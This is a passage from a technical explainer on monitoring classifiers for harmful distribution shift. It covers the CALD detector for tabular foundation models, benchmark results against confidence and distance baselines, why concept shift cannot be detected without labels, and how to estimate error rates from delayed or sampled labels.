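Drawing the classes at random makes the sets more varied, because the logits alone mostly lead to the same predictions. It also makes D3M closely related to confidence, since logits that give the normal prediction a probability of 80% will produce a different class 20% of the time. The paper reports few false alarms on benign shifts and detection rates on harmful shifts that are competitive with earlier methods.

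### CALD

In *When to Trust a PFN*, Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues (2026) adapt the idea to tabular foundation models, which they call prior-fitted networks (PFNs). Retraining such a model for every batch is impractical, so their method, Calibrated Anchor-Loss Disagreement (CALD), briefly adjusts only the decoder. The decoder is the last few layers, which turn the model's internal vector for a row into class scores. In the tests, the model had a context of 1,024 labelled rows, and CALD used another 128 labelled rows, called anchors.

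1. The model classifies a batch of 128 new rows, and CALD stores the predicted classes.
2. CALD adjusts the decoder in 50 small steps to reduce the sum of two losses: the ordinary loss on the anchors and Detectron's disagreement loss on the new rows.
3. It records the anchor loss after the last step, then restores the original decoder.
4. Before deployment, CALD does this for 50 familiar batches. In use, it raises an alarm if a new batch's anchor loss is below the 5th percentile of the familiar values.

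It may seem odd that a low loss sets off the alarm. If the new rows resemble the anchors, forcing the decoder to contradict itself on them also damages its predictions for the anchors, so the anchor loss stays high. If the new rows have very different features, the decoder can change its answers for them without affecting the anchors. Let g_a and g_e be the gradients of the anchor loss and the disagreement loss. A step of size η then changes the anchor loss by about

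−η (‖g_a‖² + g_a · g_e)

If ‖g_a‖² is 4, the loss falls by 4η when the gradients are unrelated (g_a · g_e = 0), but only by η when they conflict (g_a · g_e = −3).

The experiments support this explanation better than the formal proof does. When Nguyen and colleagues removed the disagreement loss, CALD's AUROC for separating shifted from familiar batches dropped to exactly 0.5. They also found the expected difference in gradient conflict on nine of ten datasets. The proof covers only extreme shifts, and the condition it assumes held on none of the ten datasets.

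If the operator fixes all settings in advance, the probability of an alarm on a familiar batch is at most 0.05 + 1/51, or 7%. At that rate, checking one batch an hour could produce about 12 false alarms a week. The guarantee does not apply to the main results, because the step size for each dataset was chosen using data already known to be shifted. A single fixed step size gave almost the same AUROC on average, but individual results changed by between −0.23 and +0.32.

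### Results on 14 datasets

Nguyen and colleagues tested CALD with two foundation models, TabPFN and TabICL, against 15 baselines, including confidence signals, distance signals and two-sample tests. They called a shift harmful if TabPFN's accuracy fell by more than 4.8 points, a drop that chance would rarely produce with 1,280 inputs. The table gives the percentage of shifted batches that set off an alarm, with thresholds chosen to give 5% false alarms on familiar batches. A good monitor has high values for harmful shifts and low values for benign ones.

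| Data | Dataset and change | Accuracy change, points | MSP | Mahalanobis | Nearest neighbours | CALD, TabPFN | CALD, TabICL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw table | Covertype: higher forests | −83.5 (harmful) | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Raw table | UCI Heart: another hospital | −15.6 (harmful) | 74 | 100 | 99 | 71 | 71 |
| Raw table | Bank Marketing: late 2008 | −4.4 (benign) | 100 | 95 | 100 | 98 | 100 |
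| Raw table | Folktables: another US state | −3.1 (benign) | 47 | 88 | 77 | 2 | 58 |
| Raw table | Credit Default: more educated clients | −2.8 (benign) | 45 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 24 |
| Raw table | Diabetes: planned admissions | +2.3 (benign) | 36 | 100 | 100 | 92 | 100 |
| Raw table | Adult Income: women, not men | +9.4 (benign) | 100 | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Image | PACS: art, not photographs | −27.9 (harmful) | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
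| Image | CIFAR-10.1: new photographs | −12.4 (harmful) | 96 | 55 | 10 | 100 | 99 |
| Image | Waterbirds: unusual backgrounds | −11.6 (harmful) | 100 | 18 | 97 | 46 | 99 |
| Image | Camelyon17: another hospital | −8.9 (harmful) | 97 | 43 | 95 | 19 | 100 |
| Image | CelebA: hair colour and sex paired differently | −4.5 (benign) | 37 | 100 | 100 | 73 | 3 |
| Text | CivilComments: mentions of identity groups | −7.4 (harmful) | 100 | 32 | 100 | 100 | 99 |
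| Text | Amazon: new reviewers | −1.5 (benign) | 22 | 29 | 22 | 8 | 13 |

No signal was best on every dataset. MSP caught every harmful batch on CivilComments, while Mahalanobis distance caught 32%. On UCI Heart, Mahalanobis distance caught every harmful batch and MSP caught 74%. But the distance signals also raised more false alarms. Averaged over the seven benign shifts, Mahalanobis distance raised alarms on 87% of batches and nearest neighbours on 86%, compared with 55% for MSP, 53% for CALD with TabPFN and 43% for CALD with TabICL.

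CALD's apparent advantage over MSP on benign shifts comes from the Adult Income dataset. The anchor loss separated the shifted batches perfectly on that dataset, but it rose, and the one-sided test detects only a fall, so it raised no alarm. Without Adult Income, the average alarm rate on benign shifts is 48% for MSP, 50% for CALD with TabICL and 62% for CALD with TabPFN. On harmful shifts, the average is 95% for both MSP and CALD with TabICL, and 77% for CALD with TabPFN.

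MSP's 100% on Adult Income is also misleading. In a separate test of the same shift, a signal that reacts only to falling confidence never raised an alarm, so rising confidence probably triggered the MSP alarms. An operator who ignored rises in confidence would not have received those alarms.

That separate test adds a second signal to CALD. The fall in confidence is the average probability of the correct class on labelled familiar rows minus the average MSP in the new batch. The next table gives average alarm rates for TabPFN with a fixed step size. Camelyon17 appears twice, once for each of two image encoders.

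| Alarm rule | Harmful batches | Benign batches |
|---|---|---|
| CALD only | 80% | 50% |
| Fall in confidence only | 97% | 24% |
| Both required | 77% | 17% |

Nguyen and colleagues propose requiring both signals. In their results, however, the fall in confidence alone catches far more harmful batches, raises only a few more false alarms, and does not require adjusting the decoder. The confidence signal failed on Bank Marketing, where confidence fell sharply although accuracy fell only 4.4 points. It would also miss harmful shifts that leave a classifier overconfident.

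The benchmark has several limits for anyone choosing a monitor:

- Only two raw tables had a harmful shift. Covertype lost so much accuracy that most signals caught it every time, which leaves UCI Heart as the only informative case. CALD did worse there than all three simpler signals in the table.
- Images and texts reached the monitor as features. Separate pretrained networks encoded them, and TabPFN or TabICL then classified the features as if they were table columns. The results may not apply to ordinary image or text classifiers.
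- Bank Marketing and CelebA count as benign despite losing about 4.5 points of accuracy, which some operators would want to know about.
- The baselines do not include Detectron or D3M.

CALD is also slower than the baselines. On a high-end graphics processor, it needed 8.4 seconds per batch with TabPFN and 2.8 seconds with TabICL, while the slowest baseline needed 0.67 seconds. Using 10 steps instead of 50 gave nearly the same AUROC on most datasets.

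### Why a large change can be harmless

The false alarms on benign shifts have a basic cause, which Nguyen and colleagues express as a formula. Let *r* be the factor by which a case, meaning an input with its true label, has become more common. Let the error be 1 if the classifier gets the case wrong and 0 if it gets it right. Then

fall in accuracy = average over the old data of (r − 1) × error

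Inputs that the classifier gets right contribute nothing, whether they become more or less common. Suppose inputs fall into three regions, A, B and C, and the classifier is always right in A and B and always wrong in C.

| | Before | Shift 1 | Shift 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Region A | 60% | 30% | 50% |
| Region B | 30% | 60% | 30% |
| Region C | 10% | 10% | 20% |
| Accuracy | 90% | 90% | 80% |

Shift 1 moves 30% of the inputs and does no harm, while Shift 2 moves only 10% but doubles the error rate. A monitor that measures how much the features have changed will usually react more strongly to Shift 1, because it doesn't measure where the errors are. Confidence can show where they are if it is low in region C. Labelled test data can too, but only while the errors stay in the same region.

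### Changes that no monitor can detect without labels

Two years at a bank are enough to prove that a monitor without labels can't detect pure concept shift:

- Last year, 100 people with an income of 30,000 applied, the classifier predicted that all would repay, and all did.
- This year, 100 people with an income of 30,000 applied, the classifier predicted that all would repay, and none did.

The monitor computes its signal from the inputs and the classifier, which are identical in both years. The signal is therefore the same too, however large the batch, even though accuracy has fallen from 100% to 0%.

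Nguyen and colleagues confirmed this by changing the labels of ten datasets without changing the inputs. Accuracy fell by 52 to 98 points, but on nine of the ten, CALD's AUROC stayed within 0.03 of its no-shift value. The exception was Covertype, where the sampling procedure had also slightly changed the inputs.

A monitor can often detect label shift without labels, because changing the proportions of the classes usually changes the inputs too. CALD detected label shift on seven of the ten datasets, with AUROCs of 0.92 to 1.00, although Ginsberg and colleagues state that covariate shift is the only type a monitor can identify without labels. It missed the shift on Bank Marketing and Diabetes, where the classes have similar inputs. Detecting a change in the inputs does not reveal the type of shift, as in the example of the coughing patients.

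### Delayed and sampled labels

In many systems the correct labels arrive eventually. A bank finds out within a year whether a borrower has repaid a one-year loan, and can then measure accuracy directly, even under concept shift. By then, the classifier may have been making bad decisions for months. Early labels can also mislead, because some borrowers default long before others finish repaying. After three months, most known outcomes may be defaults, so the bank should compare this year's loans with last year's at the same age.

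When labels do not arrive automatically, people can label a random sample. Suppose a classifier normally has an error rate of 5%, and reviewers check 200 random predictions each week. An alarm set at 16 or more errors goes off by chance in 4.4% of normal weeks. If the error rate doubles to 10%, the alarm goes off in about 86% of weeks. Weekly checks at this threshold produce about two false alarms a year, so an operator who checks often needs a higher threshold or a bound that allows for repeated checks.

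The sample must include predictions that the monitor accepted. Suppose a monitor rejects 1,500 of 10,000 predictions, and reviewers find 530 errors among them. They also check a random 170 of the 8,500 accepted predictions and find 4 errors. Each checked prediction stands for 50 accepted ones, so the estimated total is 530 + 4 × 50 = 730 errors, or 7.3%. The error rate among the rejected predictions alone is 35%. The estimate is rough, because one more error in the sample of accepted predictions would raise it by half a percentage point. When a batch alarm goes off, reviewers can label more of the accepted predictions to find out whether the shift is harmful. Routine sampling has to continue even when there is no alarm, since a concept shift may never cause one.
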